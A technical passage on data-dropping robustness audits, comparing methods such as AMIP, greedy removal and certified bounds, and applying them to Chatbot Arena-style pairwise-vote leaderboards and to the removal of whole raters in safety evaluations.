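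*Towards Practical Robustness Auditing for Linear Regression* (Freund and Hopkins, 2023) describes two studies in leading journals that mistakenly reported AMIP's count as the minimum number of data points that must be removed to overturn their results. In the first, on incarceration in the American South, the reported minimum was 19% of the data, but Freund and Hopkins reversed the result by removing less than 6%. In the second, on whether dictatorships exaggerate economic growth, the reported minimum was 5%, which they lowered to about 3%.

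Sometimes AMIP predicts a reversal that the refit doesn't produce. The evaluator can then keep removing the next-highest-ranked points, refitting as they go, until the sign changes. Putting points back after a reversal is also worth trying, since each one that can be restored without undoing the reversal lowers the count.

A confirmed reversal does not show that the result is unusually fragile, because removing the most influential few points shifts an estimate somewhat even in clean data. *Testing Most Influential Sets* (2025) develops a formal test of whether the shift is larger than sampling variation would produce.

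### How one point can mask another

In an invented dataset of 102 points, 100 have x equal to 1 or −1 and y equal to −x, and the other two are both at x = 100, y = 100. A straight line fitted through the origin has a slope of 0.990, which leads to the conclusion that the slope is positive. Removing the two distant points changes the slope to −1, so the drop count is two.

Neither distant point looks important by itself. Removing one lowers the slope only to 0.980 because the other still keeps it high, an effect statisticians call *masking*. Adding the two individual effects predicts a slope of 0.970 with both points removed, and AMIP predicts 0.980.

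A formula from Konrad and Kuschnig shows where the addition goes wrong. For a single coefficient, the exact fall in the slope when a set of points is removed is

(sum of x · r over the removed points) / (sum of x² over the remaining points)

where r is a point's residual in the original fit. The numerator does add up: it is 99.5 for one distant point and 199 for both. But the denominator collapses, from 20,100 on the full data to 10,100 after one removal and 100 after two. AMIP leaves the denominator at 20,100 throughout. Summing exact single deletions uses 10,100 for each point, which is better but still far from 100.

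*Most Influential Subset Selection* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2024) explains the problem using *leverage*, a number between 0 and 1 that measures how much the fitted line moves with a point when the point's y value changes. In linear regression, the true effect of deleting one point is its AMIP estimate divided by one minus its leverage. Each distant point in the example has a leverage of about 0.5, so AMIP understates its effect by half. AMIP can understate the effect of removing a group by even more. Hu and colleagues proved that the effect of removing several identical points can exceed the sum of their separate effects by an unlimited factor. In the example, removing both distant points has 202 times the effect of removing one.

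They also proved that the opposite can happen. Removing either of two points may push the estimate in the desired direction, yet removing both may push it less than removing just one of them. A method that sorts points by their individual effects and takes the top two will then choose badly, even if it computes those effects exactly.

In the invented example, AMIP still ranks the two distant points first, so refitting without them would reveal the reversal that AMIP failed to predict. This is a good reason to refit even when the predicted change looks too small to matter. In noisier data the ranking can also be wrong, and then refitting without the top-ranked points doesn't help.

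### Newton steps, exact deletions and greedy removal

The *one-step Newton* method makes a small correction to AMIP. It estimates the new parameters as

θ without S ≈ θ on the full data + H_kept⁻¹ · (sum of g_n over S)

where H_kept is the matrix of second derivatives for the remaining data only. AMIP uses the same expression with H from the full data. In linear regression the corrected version is exact for any set, and in other smooth models it is an approximation that avoids refitting. However, H_kept depends on the whole set, so the method can assess a proposed set cheaply but can't find the worst one by sorting.

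In *Approximations to worst-case data dropping*, Huang, Burt and colleagues (2024) suggest computing a Newton step for each point separately and adding the results. For a coefficient in linear regression, this is the same as the approach of Kuschnig, Zens and Crespo Cuaresma (2021), which calculates the exact effect of deleting each point and adds up the largest effects. Both methods correctly handle a single high-leverage point, but they don't handle masking because they still assume that effects add.

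*Greedy removal* does not make that assumption. It deletes the single most influential point, refits the model, recalculates every other point's effect, and repeats. In the invented example, the first deletion barely moves the slope, but it raises the effect of deleting the other distant point from 0.01 to 1.98, so the second step deletes that point. Kuschnig, Zens and Crespo Cuaresma recommended a greedy search that uses exact deletions. A variant that needs less computation uses influence scores to pick each point.

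With 4,000 items and a removal limit of 1%, greedy removal takes about 40 model fits if it uses influence scores to choose each item. If it instead computes the exact effect of every candidate deletion, it takes about 160,000 fits, unless the model has a shortcut for deleting one point, as linear regression does.

Greedy removal also never restores a point it has removed. Konrad and Kuschnig give an example with five points in which the most influential single point doesn't belong to the most influential set of three. A greedy search removes that point first, so it can't find the best set of three. The number of points a greedy search removes to overturn a conclusion is therefore only an upper bound on the smallest number that would overturn it.

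### Certified bounds for linear regression

To show that a result is robust, an evaluator needs to prove a lower bound on how many data points must be removed to reverse it. So far, researchers have proved such bounds mostly for linear regression.

Moitra and Rohatgi let each data point's weight take any value between 0 and 1. They set the coefficient of interest to zero, guess values for the others, and find the weights that keep the most data while making these coefficients the best fit. This is a linear program, which computers can solve efficiently. Their NetApprox algorithm repeats it over a grid of guesses and reports the smallest amount of data it had to remove, which is always an upper bound on the amount needed. A companion algorithm divides the possible coefficients into regions and gives a lower bound. On 156 regressions with two explanatory variables each, from a dataset of Boston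 house values, the two bounds were within a factor of two of each other in 116 cases. The grid grows so quickly with the number of variables that their experiments stopped at three.

Freund and Hopkins apply Gurobi, a commercial optimiser, to a similar problem, searching over the weights and coefficients together. This method handles about 10,000 points with 10 to 100 variables on a laptop and often finds smaller sets than AMIP does. Its upper and lower bounds often match when there are two or three variables. With more variables, it often gives no useful lower bound, as happened on 1,000 simulated points with four variables and a strong trend.

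Rubinstein and Hopkins (2024), in *Robustness Auditing for Linear Regression*, got much further by bounding AMIP's error. The sum of the k largest influence scores, plus this error bound, limits how much removing any k points can change a coefficient. If that total is too small to reverse the coefficient's sign, no set of k removals can reverse it. Their first algorithm, ACRE, gives poor bounds when the regression includes categorical variables such as language or region, because removing every point in a rare category leaves its coefficient undefined. Their second algorithm, OHARE, handles these variables.

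For the study of dictatorships and growth, which has 3,895 data points, AMIP needed 136 removals and greedy removal needed 110. OHARE certified that at least 29 are necessary, so the true drop fraction is between 0.7% and 2.8%. In one of the 14 regressions Rubinstein and Hopkins audited, all three numbers were 5, so the minimum is exactly 5. More often, the upper and lower bounds differed by a factor of about three. The certificates hold for any data. They limit how far a coefficient or a prediction can move, so they work for any threshold, not only for a change of sign. However, they cover only linear regression, which Rubinstein and Hopkins describe as a stepping stone to logistic regression and neural networks.

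Some simpler analyses have exact answers. Suppose two models answered different prompts and the claim compares their average harm scores. For any number of removals, the most influential set consists of the highest scores from one group and the lowest from the other, so we only need to find how many to remove from each. Freund and Hopkins use this fact in a sorting algorithm that is always exact and works on millions of points.

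Konrad and Kuschnig provide an exact method for quantities whose change is a ratio of two sums, as in the slope formula above. It starts with a guess, η, for the largest achievable change, and gives each point the score x · r + η · x². It removes the k highest-scoring points, uses the actual change as the new η, and repeats until the set stops changing. They prove that the final set is the most influential one of size k. If the regression has other variables, the method first subtracts their estimated effects from x and y and keeps the adjusted values fixed. A full refit would re-estimate those effects, so the guarantee doesn't apply to it.

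The table compares the main methods. N is the number of data points and k is the number removed. The times in seconds and minutes come from a simulation by Huang, Burt and colleagues with 75,000 points and 50 variables on a personal computer, except where the table gives another size.

| Method | Fits needed for a general model | Time in linear regression | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|
| AMIP | 1, plus 1 to check | 0.03 seconds | Upper bound, if the refit reverses |
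| Summed Newton steps | 1, plus 1 to check | Same calculation as summed exact deletions | Upper bound, if the refit reverses |
| Summed exact deletions | About N | 0.05 seconds | Upper bound, if the refit reverses |
| Greedy, influence scores | About k | 63 seconds | Upper bound, if the sign reverses |
| Greedy, exact deletions | About k × N | 76 seconds | Upper bound, if the sign reverses |
| NetApprox | Linear regression only | 60 minutes | Upper bound, close to the truth under conditions on the data |
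| Gurobi program | Linear regression only | 4 minutes | Upper bound, and a useful lower bound with two or three variables |
| OHARE | Linear regression only | 4 seconds to 9 minutes for 3,800 to 23,400 points | Lower bound, always valid |
| Ratio method | Ratios of sums only | Proportional to N for each round | Exact for each k, with adjustments held fixed |

Gurobi's results improve if it starts from a solution with fractional weights. This "warm start" took 66 minutes with only 10 variables.

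### Which data defeat which methods

Huang, Burt and colleagues compared seven of these methods on linear regressions in which removing 1% of the data or less could reverse a coefficient's sign. They count a failure "without re-run" when a method fails to predict the reversal. A failure "with re-run" is more serious, because refitting the regression without the points the method picked also does not change the sign.

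They built three of the datasets, each with 1,000 ordinary points and one or ten unusual ones. In the first, the ordinary points slope downwards and a single outlier sits at x = y = 1,000,000. The second has ten distant points that follow the same downward trend as the rest but are so much higher that a line fitted to all the points slopes upwards (a case of Simpson's paradox). In the third, the ordinary points have almost no horizontal spread, so ten others largely determine the slope. The real datasets cover gene activity in mice, house prices in Ames, Iowa, and body measurements of sparrows. "Found" in this table means that the method passed with a re-run.

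| Method | One outlier | Simpson's paradox | Little spread | Genes | Houses | Sparrows |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AMIP | Missed | Missed | Missed | Missed | Missed | Found |
| Summed exact deletions | Found | Missed | Missed | Missed | Missed | Found |
| Greedy, influence scores | Missed | Found | Found | Found | Found | Found |
| Greedy, exact deletions | Found | Found | Found | Found | Found | Found |
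| NetApprox | Found | Found | Found | Found | Found | Missed |
| Gurobi program | Missed | Missed | Missed | Missed | Found | Missed |
| Gurobi, warm start | Found | Found | Found | Missed | Found | Missed |

AMIP misses the single outlier because the outlier pulls the fitted line almost exactly through itself. This makes its residual close to zero, and the other factor in its influence score shrinks too. Deleting the outlier changes the slope by about 2, but its influence score is 0.000000002, lower than that of an ordinary point in the middle of the data. This happens only when the outlier is extreme enough; at x = y = 10,000, it still had the highest score.

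Masking explains the next two columns. In the Simpson's paradox data, AMIP and summed exact deletions each picked eight of the ten distant points and two ordinary ones. The two distant points left in the data kept the slope positive, at 0.28.

Greedy removal with exact deletions passed every test because it deals with both problems. Exact deletion reveals a lone outlier that influence scores miss, and refitting after each removal exposes points that others were masking. The mathematical programs failed for different reasons. On the sparrow data, NetApprox correctly found that one point had to be removed but chose the wrong sparrow. Both Gurobi versions returned four sparrows, which reversed the sign but exceeded the 1% limit.

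These tests don't show that greedy removal is reliable in general. Huang, Burt and colleagues also constructed a dataset on which it fails, with ten outliers in a tight cluster. Each has a negligible residual and a leverage of at most a tenth, so none looks like a good first deletion. They found no realistic example of this failure among small removals, but greedy removal can perform badly when more data must be removed. In one of Moitra and Rohatgi's regressions on the Boston data, it discarded 90% of the sample before the effect disappeared, while NetApprox had to discard only 27%. The variable of interest, the share of land zoned for large lots, was zero in the other 73% of districts. A safety dataset with a marker for a rare language or attack type could have a similar structure.

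Most safety evaluations produce yes/no verdicts or votes, and linear regression is often the wrong model for these. A verdict can't take an extreme value, though a prompt can still have high leverage through its length or category. Huang, Burt and colleagues leave open how well the methods perform on models with such restricted outcomes. Hu and colleagues report that recalculating scores after each removal also helped in classification tasks and neural networks, which is some reason to prefer greedy methods there too.

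### Choosing a method

The choice depends mostly on the type of analysis and the cost of a refit.

- With very few units, try every subset. Thirty scenarios have only 4,525 subsets of one, two or three, and the answer is exact up to that size.
- For yes/no verdicts on shared items, count directly. For average scores from two separate groups, use Freund and Hopkins's sorting algorithm.
- For a single ratio, such as a weighted average, use Konrad and Kuschnig's method.
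- For the sign of a linear regression coefficient, use greedy removal with exact deletions, which takes around a minute for 75,000 points and 50 variables. Up to about 30,000 points, add OHARE for a lower bound. It needs tens of gigabytes of memory at the upper end.
- For logistic regression and other smooth models that take seconds to fit, run AMIP first. If the refit doesn't reverse the conclusion, try greedy removal with influence scores. Newton steps are a better guide than influence scores when some items have high leverage.
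- For models that take hours to train, one AMIP or Newton search and one refit may be all that is affordable. A reversal is still conclusive, but a failure to find one is weak evidence of robustness.

To test the fragility of a claim about statistical significance, you need a method that lets φ include a standard error. AMIP and greedy removal allow this, but the certified bounds don't.

Whatever the method, Huang, Burt and colleagues recommend plotting the data, including residuals against leverage. AMIP missed the outlier at one million, which would be obvious in a scatter plot.

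## Testing rankings built from pairwise votes

Chatbot Arena ranks dozens of models using its users' votes between pairs of them. The dataset that researchers have tested most contains 57,477 votes on 64 models, an average of fewer than 30 votes per pair. Because comparing two models using only the votes between them would ignore most of the data, the ranking comes from a statistical model fitted to all the votes. A vote between two models can therefore shift the scores of all the others.

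### How votes become scores

The *Bradley-Terry model*, published in 1952, gives each competitor i a score θ_i and makes the chance of winning depend only on the score difference:

P(i beats j) = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ_i − θ_j))

Two models with equal scores each win half the time. A lead of 1 gives the stronger model a 73% chance of winning, and a lead of 3.5 gives it 97%. Adding the same amount to every score doesn't change these probabilities, so the analyst fixes one model's score at zero.

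For vote n, let x_n be a list with 1 for the first model, −1 for the second and 0 for all the others. Let y_n be 1 if the first model won and 0 if it lost, and let p_n be the chance of winning that the fitted scores give it. The scores that make the observed votes most likely satisfy

sum over *n* of x_n · (y_n − p_n) = 0

In words, each model's expected number of wins equals the number it actually won.

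This basic version cannot represent ties. Chatbot Arena handled them by counting a decisive vote as two identical results and a tie as one win and one loss, which makes a tie worth half a win. Ties therefore count against strong models. A model with a 97% chance of winning scores 0.47 below expectation when it ties, close to the 0.5 shortfall from losing to an equal.

### How far one vote can move a score

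Give each vote a weight w_n, so that the condition becomes a weighted sum. Differentiating it with respect to one vote's weight gives

x_n · (y_n − p_n) − (XᵀVX) · dθ/dw_n = 0

where X stacks the x_n as rows and V is a diagonal matrix of the values p_n(1 − p_n). Rearranging gives the influence score:

dθ/dw_n = (XᵀVX)⁻¹ · x_n · (y_n − p_n)

Huang and colleagues' printed formula for this derivative contains an extra factor of p_n(1 − p_n). The factor doesn't follow from the condition above, and Oyarhoseini and colleagues derive the same quantity without it. An example with two models confirms that the factor is an error. If A beats B in 60 votes out of 100, A's lead is ln(60/40), or 0.405. Removing one of A's wins lowers the lead to ln(59/40), a fall of 0.0168. The formula without the extra factor predicts a fall of 0.0167, while the printed one predicts 0.0040.

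The difference matters because of *upsets*, votes in which a strong model loses to a weak one. If a model loses a match it was 97% likely to win, the residual (the gap between y and p) is 0.97 in size, compared with 0.5 for a loss between equals. The correct formula therefore gives the upset nearly twice the weight of the ordinary loss, whereas the formula with the extra factor would give it less than a quarter of that loss's weight. The search by Huang and colleagues did pick out upsets, so the extra factor is probably a misprint and not a fault in their code. Their reversals would stand either way, because they refitted the ranking model after each removal.

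A conclusion about a ranking concerns the gap between two scores, so the position of the vote matters too. When every model has met many others, a vote between the two leaders moves both of their scores, in opposite directions. A vote between one leader and a third model moves mainly that leader's score. If the leaders have similar amounts of data, the effects on the gap compare roughly as follows:

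| Vote removed | Relative effect on the gap |
|---|---|
| One leader beat the other | 1.0 |
| One leader lost to a much weaker model (97% likely to win) | 0.97 |
| One leader lost to an equally strong third model | 0.5 |
| Neither leader took part | Close to 0 |

So when one of the two leading models loses a vote to a much weaker model, that vote changes the gap between the leaders about as much as a direct vote between them. It changes the gap more if the leader that lost has less data than the other, because each vote then moves its score further.

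### From two models to a top five

Model i ranks above model j when θ_i − θ_j is positive, and AMIP can test the sign of this difference directly. A claim about which models are in the top *k* fails if any model in that group falls below any model outside it.

With M models, there are k(M − k) pairs to check for the top k, or 295 for the top five of 64. Huang and colleagues start with the pair whose scores are closest and run AMIP on it, including the refit. If the order hasn't reversed, they move to the next pair. They can remove votes between any two models, including models outside the pair. On about 50,000 votes, a top-five check took under three minutes on a laptop.

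### Removals that changed first place

Huang and colleagues ran this test on seven sets of votes about language models and two sets of sports results. Besides Chatbot Arena and MT-bench, they used platforms where people compare web applications (WebDev Arena), answers about images (Vision Arena) and answers from models with a search engine (Search Arena). The table shows how many removals put a different competitor in first place. The refit confirmed the reversal in all nine cases.

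| Data | Judge | Votes or games | Removed | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena | People | 57,477 | 2 | 0.003% |
| NBA basketball, 50 teams | None | 109,892 | 17 | 0.015% |
| Chatbot Arena | Language model | 49,938 | 9 | 0.018% |
| Vision Arena | People | About 29,850 | 28 | 0.09% |
| WebDev Arena | People | 10,501 | 18 | 0.17% |
| Search Arena | People | 24,069 | 61 | 0.25% |
| MT-bench | Language model | At least 2,180 | 40 | Under 1.9% |
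| ATP tennis, 10 players | None | 278 | 6 | 2.2% |
| MT-bench | Experts | 3,355 | 92 | 2.7% |

(The figure of 2,180 comes from an earlier version of the paper, which left out ties.)

The basketball figure probably overstates the number of games removed. The source file lists each game twice, once for each team, and 14 of the 17 removed rows form seven adjacent pairs. If each pair is one game, the removed rows would cover ten distinct games. Checking for duplicate rows before counting removals would prevent this kind of overcount in a drop test.

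Lower places on Chatbot Arena were mostly just as easy to change. Removing a single vote was enough to change the top ten or the top twenty, and removing three changed the top five, but changing the top three took 29 removals. The three votes removed in the top-five case were all wins by Qwen1.5-72B over a GPT-4 model. Removing them dropped Qwen below Mistral Medium, even though none of the three votes involved Mistral Medium. Every vote that the search removed involved at least one of the two models that changed places, as expected from the influence formula.

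Neither human nor automated votes gave consistently more robust rankings. Changing first place on Chatbot Arena took fewer removals with human votes (two against nine), but on MT-bench it took more (92 against 40). The top three on Chatbot Arena were slightly easier to change with automated votes. The Chatbot Arena comparison also depends on how ties are treated. In the earlier version of the paper, without ties, the order was reversed, with nine removals needed for human votes and four for automated votes. Neither version isolates the effect of the judge, because the human and automated files contain different numbers of votes.

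### The two votes that decided first place

On the full Chatbot Arena data, Huang and colleagues report that two versions of OpenAI's GPT-4 ranked highest, with GPT-4-0125-preview first and GPT-4-1106-preview second. In the two removed votes, one of them lost to Vicuna-13B, ranked 22nd, and to StripedHyena-Nous-7B, ranked 45th.

The paper contradicts itself about which GPT-4 model lost. The main text names GPT-4-1106-preview, while the appendices name GPT-4-0125-preview and report that it fell from first place when the losses were removed. The appendices' account can't be right, because removing one of a model's losses from a Bradley-Terry fit never lowers that model relative to any other. If GPT-4-1106-preview rose to first, the removed losses were its own. But one line in the appendices lists GPT-4-1106-preview as the original leader, so the paper may have mixed up the ranks rather than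 the votes, in which case GPT-4-0125-preview rose to first. Either way, removing two of a model's losses to much weaker models moved it into first place.

One prompt asked how to package Python classes so that others could install them, and the other asked for C++ projects for a student's CV. Huang and colleagues showed both pairs of responses to GPT-5.1. In both cases, it preferred the GPT-4 response that the voter had rejected. It rated the differences 4.5 and 5 on a five-point scale, where 5 means one response is clearly better.

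The search selects votes with large residuals, so it will tend to return surprising votes from any dataset, and its results here don't show that Chatbot Arena voters are careless. If a model wins 97% of its matches against a weak opponent, 3% of the votes will be upsets even when everyone votes in good faith. The Bradley-Terry model doesn't take prompts into account, so any other vote in which the same GPT-4 model lost to Vicuna-13B has exactly the same influence as these two.

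In the version without ties, all nine removed votes were head-to-head wins by GPT-4-0125-preview over GPT-4-1106-preview. A switch from head-to-head votes to upsets is unsurprising when the two kinds of vote have almost equal influence.

### Reversing and adding votes

Oyarhoseini and colleagues repeated the test on seven of these datasets and also tried reversing votes and adding new ones. They allowed changes to at most 5% of the data. In the table, "Added" means the search could choose both the pair of models and the winner.

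| Data | Removed (Huang and colleagues) | Removed (Oyarhoseini and colleagues) | Reversed | Added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena, people | 2 | 5 | 3 | 9 |
| Chatbot Arena, language model | 9 | 9 | 6 | 21 |
| Vision Arena | 28 | 50 | 25 | None found |
| WebDev Arena | 18 | 179 | 12 | None found |
| MT-bench, experts | 92 | 92 | 46 | None found |
| NBA basketball | 17 | 24 | 15 | 55 |
| ATP tennis | 6 | 6 | 3 | 9 |

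Reversing a vote has more effect than removing it because, in the influence formula, removal takes away the residual y − p, while reversal changes y by a full point. When two models are evenly matched, the residual is 0.5, so one reversal has the effect of two removals. Reversing an upset has only slightly more effect than removing it, but reversing a win that the model had a 90% chance of getting has ten times the effect.

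The "none found" results in the last column are harder to believe, and probably reflect the limits of the search more than the stability of the rankings. Adding a vote in which the rival beats the leader should have about the same effect as removing one in which the leader beat the rival. If 50 removals change first place on Vision Arena, about 50 additions should too, yet the search found nothing within its budget of almost 1,500. This is probably because the search ranks each possible pairing and winner once and works down the list, so it never adds the same result twice. MT-bench has six models and therefore only 30 possible results, so the search could add at most 30 votes, far fewer than the 92 removals needed to change first place.

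### Why one team needed two removals and the other five

The two teams agree exactly on three datasets and disagree on four. Different handling of ties doesn't seem to explain the disagreements, although leaving ties out raised the count on Chatbot Arena from two to nine. Both papers describe the same rule. Oyarhoseini and colleagues enter every vote twice, once from each model's side, so a decisive vote counts as two identical results and a tie counts as a win for each side. This gives the same likelihood as the weighting that Huang and colleagues use. The teams also disagree on basketball games, which can't end in a tie.

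The search methods, as described, don't explain it either. Oyarhoseini and colleagues test one removal, then two, then three, trying every pair that could change the result at each step. This search should do at least as well as one that starts from the closest pair. They also use the one-step Newton correction instead of plain influence scores, but the correction is tiny when each vote is one of thousands. The explanation is probably in the code or in how each team prepared the data, but neither paper gives enough detail to find it.

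If both teams fitted the same model to the same votes, the 18 removals that Huang and colleagues found are a better upper bound for WebDev Arena than 179, which is very loose. The other team's own results also suggest this. On its other six datasets, changing the result took 1.5 to 2 times as many removals as reversals, but on WebDev Arena it took 15 times as many. A ratio that high is possible when almost every useful vote was an expected result, because removing expected results changes little. Huang and colleagues' 18 removals are 1.5 times the number of reversals, which fits the other datasets much better.

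A drop count from one search can therefore be ten times too high on a real leaderboard. Greedy removal might lower some of these counts further, but Huang and colleagues leave it to future work because they only needed to show that small damaging sets exist.

### Removing a whole model

When a leaderboard retires an old model, it also drops all of that model's votes. Oyarhoseini and colleagues removed the single most influential model from each dataset and refitted the ranking to the remaining data. On the human votes from Chatbot Arena, this removed 6.2% of the data, moved 28 other models, one of them by ten places, and made five changes to the membership of the top ten. In the basketball data, removing one team and 0.5% of the games moved 27 teams, one of them by 13 places. On MT-bench, removing one model eliminated 30.3% of the votes but changed no other model's position.

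Removing a competitor can reorder the others because the Bradley-Terry model assumes that one score describes a model's strength against every opponent. But a model may do unusually well against one particular opponent, and its score includes that advantage until that opponent is removed. Some of the reshuffling is noise, since 6.2% of the Chatbot Arena votes is over 3,500 votes. The number of matches a model had played best predicted how much its removal mattered, but the correlation was only 0.41.

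### Why MT-bench is harder to overturn

MT-bench's human votes come from 58 expert raters, mostly graduate students. Changing its top-ranked model requires removing 2.7% of the votes, almost 800 times the share needed on Chatbot Arena. Huang and colleagues think the likely reason is MT-bench's expert raters and carefully written questions. A simpler explanation is that MT-bench's top model had a larger lead and fewer competitors.

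The number of competitors matters more than one might expect. Take an idealised leaderboard of M nearly equal models on which every pair meets n times. Removing one of the leader's wins over its closest rival narrows the gap by 4/(nM), so closing a lead of δ takes about δnM/4 removals. The total number of votes is nM(M − 1)/2. Dividing one by the other gives

drop fraction ≈ δ / (2(M − 1))

For the same lead, the drop fraction on a leaderboard with 64 models is less than a twelfth of that on a leaderboard with six. Even if everyone votes carefully, removing about five of 57,477 votes on 64 models would overturn a lead of 0.01, which means winning 50.25% of the time.

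The number of votes enters the formula only through M and δ. Collecting ten times as many votes at the same lead raises the drop count tenfold and leaves the drop fraction unchanged. The ICML keynote abstract makes the general point that sensitivity "does not disappear as data accrues".

Several results favour the simpler explanation:

- GPT-4, the leader on MT-bench, won 62.75% of its decisive matches against the runner-up. On Chatbot Arena the corresponding figure was 55.17%.
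- Second place on MT-bench is much less secure than first. Oyarhoseini and colleagues moved the third model into the top two by removing 13 votes, or 0.39%. The same experts and the same questions produced both results.
- Huang and colleagues removed all matches involving the second-placed model on Chatbot Arena, and the number of removals needed to unseat the leader rose from two to 38. When they removed the models in second to fifth place, it rose to 63. The voters and the kinds of prompt hadn't changed, only the distance to the nearest rival.
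- The sports data have no raters or prompts at all, yet they show the same spread. Tennis, with ten players, has a drop fraction close to MT-bench's, and basketball, with 50 teams, has one close to Chatbot Arena's.

Better raters could still help by widening the lead, because random votes pull every win rate towards 50%, but the effect is modest. If a fifth of the votes on MT-bench were random, GPT-4's win rate against the runner-up would fall from 62.75% to about 60%, and its lead on the score scale would shrink by about a fifth. That much carelessness can't account for a difference of several hundred times. Testing the experts' contribution properly would require experts and ordinary users to judge the same responses from the same models.

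Small gaps between the top models make these rankings fragile, and the ranking method isn't really at fault. Two refusal rates that differ by a tenth of a percentage point also have a tiny drop fraction, and comparing them involves no Bradley-Terry model. The Decoder's *Popular LLM ranking platforms are statistically fragile, new study warns* instead describes the method as breaking down when the gaps at the top are small.

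### What carries over to safety rankings

None of these votes concern safety, but the same mathematics applies if raters choose the safer of two responses. How easily such a ranking reverses depends on the number of models, the size of the lead and the rule for ties. On an idealised leaderboard of ten equally matched models, a leader that wins 55% of the time against its closest rival has a drop fraction of about 1.1%. With 30 models and the same lead, it would be about 0.35%. A safety leaderboard that adds models without widening the gaps between them will therefore look more fragile by this measure, even if its votes are just as good, so any report of a drop fraction for a vote-based ranking needs to include the number of models.

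Ties are likely to be more common in safety comparisons, because two well-behaved models will often both refuse a harmful request. If each tie counts as half a win, easy prompts that every model refuses will bring the scores closer together and make the order easier to reverse. If ties are dropped, the ranking depends only on the few prompts where the models behaved differently. Neither choice is obviously right. On Chatbot Arena the choice changed the drop count by more than a factor of four, so it makes sense to run the test both ways.

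Upsets also mean something different in safety evaluations. When a user prefers Vicuna-13B's Python instructions to GPT-4's, it is reasonable to guess that the user made a mistake. But when a rater judges that a usually safe model gave the more dangerous of two responses, the vote may record the kind of rare failure the evaluation is meant to find. The influence score doesn't distinguish between these cases, so if a safety ranking depends on two upsets, someone has to read the responses to learn whether the votes were misclicks or reflect genuine failures.

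Rare failures also cause a technical problem. In the Bradley-Terry model, a competitor that never loses or ties has no finite score, because a higher score always fits its record better. If a very safe model has lost only one vote and tied none, removing that vote sends its score to infinity and puts it above every model with a finite score. Influence scores are based on the assumption that changes are small and smooth, so they would badly underestimate this jump. Refitting the model would reveal the jump, but some software adds a small penalty that keeps scores finite. The size of the penalty then partly determines the ranking.

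The test also has to use the same calculation as the published ranking. According to LMArena's *Arena-Rank*, the code behind the platform's current leaderboards reweights the data to treat models with fewer votes fairly. Removing a vote that has more weight moves the ranking further, so the drop counts from the older files, which cover models from the GPT-4 era, may not hold for today's leaderboards. Someone who wants to rig a ranking can also use influence scores to choose which votes to cast, but a ranking can have a tiny drop count without any dishonest votes.

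## Removing whole raters, rater groups and automated judges

The searches in the previous section could remove single votes from anywhere in the data. In safety work, people often worry instead that one rater, one group of raters or one automated judge decided the result. Testing for this means removing every judgement from that source, including those that went against the conclusion.

Suppose a rater cast 100 votes between models A and B, 60 for A and 40 for B. Removing the rater lowers A's lead by 20 votes, whereas a search that could pick any 100 votes might lower it by 100. Removing whole raters therefore changes the lead less than removing the same number of votes chosen individually. But an evaluation may have only a few raters, so removing one can still reverse its conclusion.

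Influence scores extend easily to this case. A rater's score is the sum of the scores of all their judgements:

Ψ_r = sum of ψ_n over every judgement *n* by rater *r*

Positive and negative scores partly cancel in this sum. When two models are nearly level, a careless rater who votes at random will have a total close to zero, even if some of those votes are very influential. A rater who consistently leans towards one model will have a large total, so rater removal selects for consistent leanings rather than the surprising votes that vote removal mostly selects.

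The expert votes in MT-bench would be good data for testing the effect of removing whole raters. Its 58 experts cast 3,355 votes, about 58 each, and the smallest set of votes known to change first place when removed has 92. Unless a much smaller set exists, removing one expert with a typical number of votes can't change the leader. Removing two could do so only if nearly all their votes helped the current leader.

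### The procedure

1. Write down how ratings become labels and how labels become the conclusion, including what happens when raters tie.
2. Leave out each rater in turn, then recompute the labels, the scores and the conclusion.
3. Do the same for small sets of raters. Even 123 raters have only 302,621 sets of three, which a computer can check quickly if the conclusion is a simple rate. For a Bradley-Terry ranking, use the summed influence scores to choose promising sets and refit without them.
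4. Leave out each group that might share a standard, such as all the experts or everyone from one country, and each automated judge.
5. Compare each group removal with random removals of the same number of raters. Losing a large group adds noise, so some reordering would happen anyway.

Recomputing the labels in step 2 is easy to forget. Deleting a rater's rows but keeping the published majority labels leaves the results unchanged, so every conclusion would pass.

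**Mean scores** are the easy case. If all R raters score both models on the same items, the overall gap is the average of the raters' own gaps, g_r. Without rater *r* it becomes

(R × gap − g_r) / (R − 1)

The most damaging set of any size contains the raters with the largest gaps, so sorting them gives an exact drop count.

When a rater scores both models, the rater's strictness doesn't affect the comparison. A rater who marks everything two points lower lowers both models' scores equally, so the gap between them stays the same. Only a bias towards one of the models changes that gap. But strictness does affect the result if a strict rater saw mostly one model's responses, or if the claim compares one model with a fixed limit.

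When five raters set a label by majority vote, removing one can change the label only if the vote was 3–2 and that rater was in the majority. The result is then a 2–2 tie, so the tie rule decides the label. Removing two raters can flip the label outright. Influence scores can't detect these changes, because slightly lowering a rater's weight leaves every majority as it was. The evaluator has to recompute the labels without the removed raters.

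*ClinicalBench* (2026), a test of systems that answer questions from hospital records, shows how much the tie rule can matter. Three raters judged two versions of a system on 50 questions, and by majority label one version led by 24 percentage points. One rater was the paper's lead author, so the paper also reports results without that person. With the two remaining raters, the lead is 22 points if both must accept an answer and 10 points if one is enough. The lead is 30 points using only one of these raters and 2 points, or one question, using only the other. The same version led in every case.

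### A worked example with five raters

Suppose five raters each score two models for safety, and the first model's score minus the second's is 12, 1, 0, −1 and −2 points. The mean gap is 2 points, so the first model looks safer. Removing the first rater changes the mean to −0.5 and reverses the order. The drop count is one rater, or 20%.

AMIP just misses this reversal. The first rater's influence score is (12 − 2)/5, or 2 points, so AMIP predicts a gap of exactly zero after the removal. The gap actually falls by 2.5 points, because the remaining four raters each count for more. With so few raters, there is no need to approximate, since the gap can be recomputed exactly after each removal.

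A correctly calculated confidence interval already shows the problem. The five gaps have a standard deviation of 5.7, so the standard error of their mean is 5.7/√5, or about 2.55. With only five raters, the 95% interval runs from about −5 to 9, which includes zero.

The warning disappears if the analyst treats every rating as independent. Suppose each of the five raters scored both models on 400 prompts, and the differences between the two models' scores have a standard deviation of 20 points across prompts. The 2,000 differences then give a standard error of 0.45 and an interval from 1.1 to 2.9, which appears to establish a real difference. The drop test reveals this mistake and identifies the rater on whom the result depends. That rater may have misunderstood the task, or may be the only one who knew enough chemistry to recognise dangerous answers.

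The five gaps don't determine what result majority labels would give. The first rater could change a majority label only on prompts where the other four split evenly, so a majority rule limits the influence of one unusual rater, even if that rater were the chemist.

### Experts against crowd workers

In *Whose Gold?*, Jha (2026) tested what happens when one whole group of raters replaces another. The main data come from MultiPref, which contains 10,461 comparisons between responses from six models. Two crowd workers and two screened experts judged each comparison. Jha ranked the models on general preference, not safety.

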